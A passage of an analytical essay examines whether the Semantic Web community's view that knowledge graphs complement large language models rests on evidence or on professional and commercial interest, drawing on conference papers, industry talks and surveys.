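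Eight papers written partly for fun are weak evidence of what the community believed. Of the 51 people in the audience who completed a survey, 47% gave the topics only a medium score for credibility. The interviews are more useful because the authors spoke seriously in them. Most had asked themselves what would keep the Semantic Web relevant for another 20 years. One wanted to stop it from becoming "just a small AI community" that follows hypes and repeats old mistakes.

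CEUR-WS, a free publisher of workshop proceedings, objected to the track's volume. It doesn't allow AI systems as co-authors, which the call for papers had encouraged, and it did not want to publish invented results and references that search engines might index as real. The organisers withdrew the volume and put it on the open archive Zenodo.

### The forgotten wave

The field's worry about its relevance began before ChatGPT. *Semantic Web And Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) examined 16 published drawings of AI's history as a series of booms ("summers") and slumps ("winters"), converting each to a scale from +10 at its highest point to −10 at its lowest. The years from 1995 to 2010 generally come out as a winter. None of the drawings shows the Semantic Web as a boom, although it was an active research area after 2001 and its founders had wanted software agents to act on people's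 behalf. The ACM's standard subject classification for computer science also places the Semantic Web under information systems, not AI.

Pitkäranta and Hyvönen conclude that historians of AI have forgotten the Semantic Web as a wave of AI. Another reading is that the Semantic Web produced a great deal of research but had much less effect on the public and investors, which is mostly what the drawings show. Hyvönen also builds linked-data services, so he has a stake in the answer. Many Semantic Web researchers felt overlooked when language models arrived, and the renewed interest in agents gave them a chance to present their work as AI again.

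### Commercial demand

Much of the enthusiasm about demand for ontologies comes from companies that sell tools for building them, and the evidence from elsewhere is patchy. Sequeda lists Bosch, Siemens, Hitachi, Samsung, Amazon, IBM, Rockwell and Huawei among the companies that gave presentations at ISWC 2025. Several build factories or machines and want graphs for their own operations. Hitachi showed a way of using an ontology to specify what a language model should extract from news reports about natural events that could disrupt a supply chain. Samsung gave stronger evidence of demand than a talk by buying the company behind RDFox, a fast triple store with a reasoner that began as university research.

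Industry's interest in combining language models with knowledge representation seems recent. None of the 11 papers in ISWC 2024's industry track mentions language models in its title. At ESWC seven months later, three of the seven industry talks mentioned language models or generative AI, including one on querying company data by revealing an ontology to the model step by step. The call for ISWC's 2026 industry track (Amara, 2026, *ISWC 2026 Industry Track*) lists graph-enhanced language models, agentic AI and "business value" among its topics. These numbers are small and come from two different conferences, and they don't measure how much companies are spending on these projects.

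Sequeda is not neutral either, since he had agreed to look for sponsors for the next ISWC and used his report to invite companies to support it.

There is even less evidence on academic jobs. In July 2026 FIZ Karlsruhe, a German research institute, advertised for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers in ontologies and neuro-symbolic AI, according to W3C's *semantic-web@w3.org from July 2026* (2026). The advertisement shows how one institute now describes such posts, but not whether the posts lost before 2023 have come back.

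### Did evidence or interest produce the agreement?

By the end of 2024, the consensus at ISWC was that LLMs and knowledge representation complemented each other, and attendees from KMi reported a feeling that the community was finally benefiting from 25 years of work. The evidence may have led people to this view, but it was also the view that best preserved the value of their existing skills.

The timing supports the explanation of professional interest. Razniewski and colleagues took the position in 2021, based on a handful of prompts to GPT-3, and the fictional papers of early 2023 included it in the futures they imagined. Sequeda's first insurance experiment came later in 2023, and the independent tests of ontology checks and GraphRAG came after that. But the position may still have been a good early guess, and GPT-3's errors were real.

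Agreement at a Semantic Web conference such as ISWC is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a researcher who decided in 2023 that graphs were obsolete would probably have stopped submitting papers there. The remaining researchers would agree that graphs were still useful, even if nobody had changed their mind.

The strongest evidence that loyalty to KR can't be the whole explanation is that outsiders also took up graphs. The ACL community had little stake in ontologies, yet it published about twice as many papers combining graphs with language models as ISWC did, and the GraphRAG team at Microsoft chose to build graphs when it could have used text alone. This doesn't show that graphs work, because Ghemmaz and colleagues searched only for papers that use both technologies, so they couldn't count people who tried a graph and dropped it.

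Comparing academics with vendors is of limited help in judging the effect of commercial interest. The ontology check in data.world's product did much better on the insurance questions than a similar one did on UniProt for Orzechowski and colleagues, who had nothing to sell. But their study used newer models and a different graph, so commercial interest is only one possible cause of the gap. The two groups also have close ties. WU Vienna's *24th International Semantic Web Conference, ISWC-C 2025* (2025) lists Google and Metaphacts, which sells knowledge graph software, as sponsors of that year's ISWC. Graphwise's *International Semantic Web Conference 2026* (2026) lists the company, another vendor, as a partner of the 2026 conference, where it is helping to teach a tutorial. Academics whose students go to work for such companies also gain if graphs stay in demand.

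Several researchers changed their claims as the models improved. Razniewski first argued that language models could not serve as knowledge bases, but later extracted one, GPTKB, from their memory. Sequeda first defended a formal ontology, but later accepted a less rigorous one if a model works better with it. They would have had little reason to change their claims if they were only protecting their expertise.

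The reasons for combining KR with language models changed, though, while the recommendation stayed the same. The manifesto had used common sense as one of its arguments for KR. By 2025 Hogan and colleagues had conceded common sense to language models, but they still recommended combining the two technologies. Different people wrote the manifesto, so no one had reversed their own position. But when a recommendation stays the same after losing one of its main arguments, it needs a clear statement of what would overturn it.

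Researchers could test whether graphs still help language models by writing new questions for each generation of models, giving one copy of the model a graph and another the same information as plain text, and publishing the difference in performance. Those who recommend graphs because of the evidence should be willing to say in advance how small the difference would have to get, and for how many generations, before they stopped. A second study could follow everyone who published at ISWC in 2019, including those who have since left, and ask what they now use and why.
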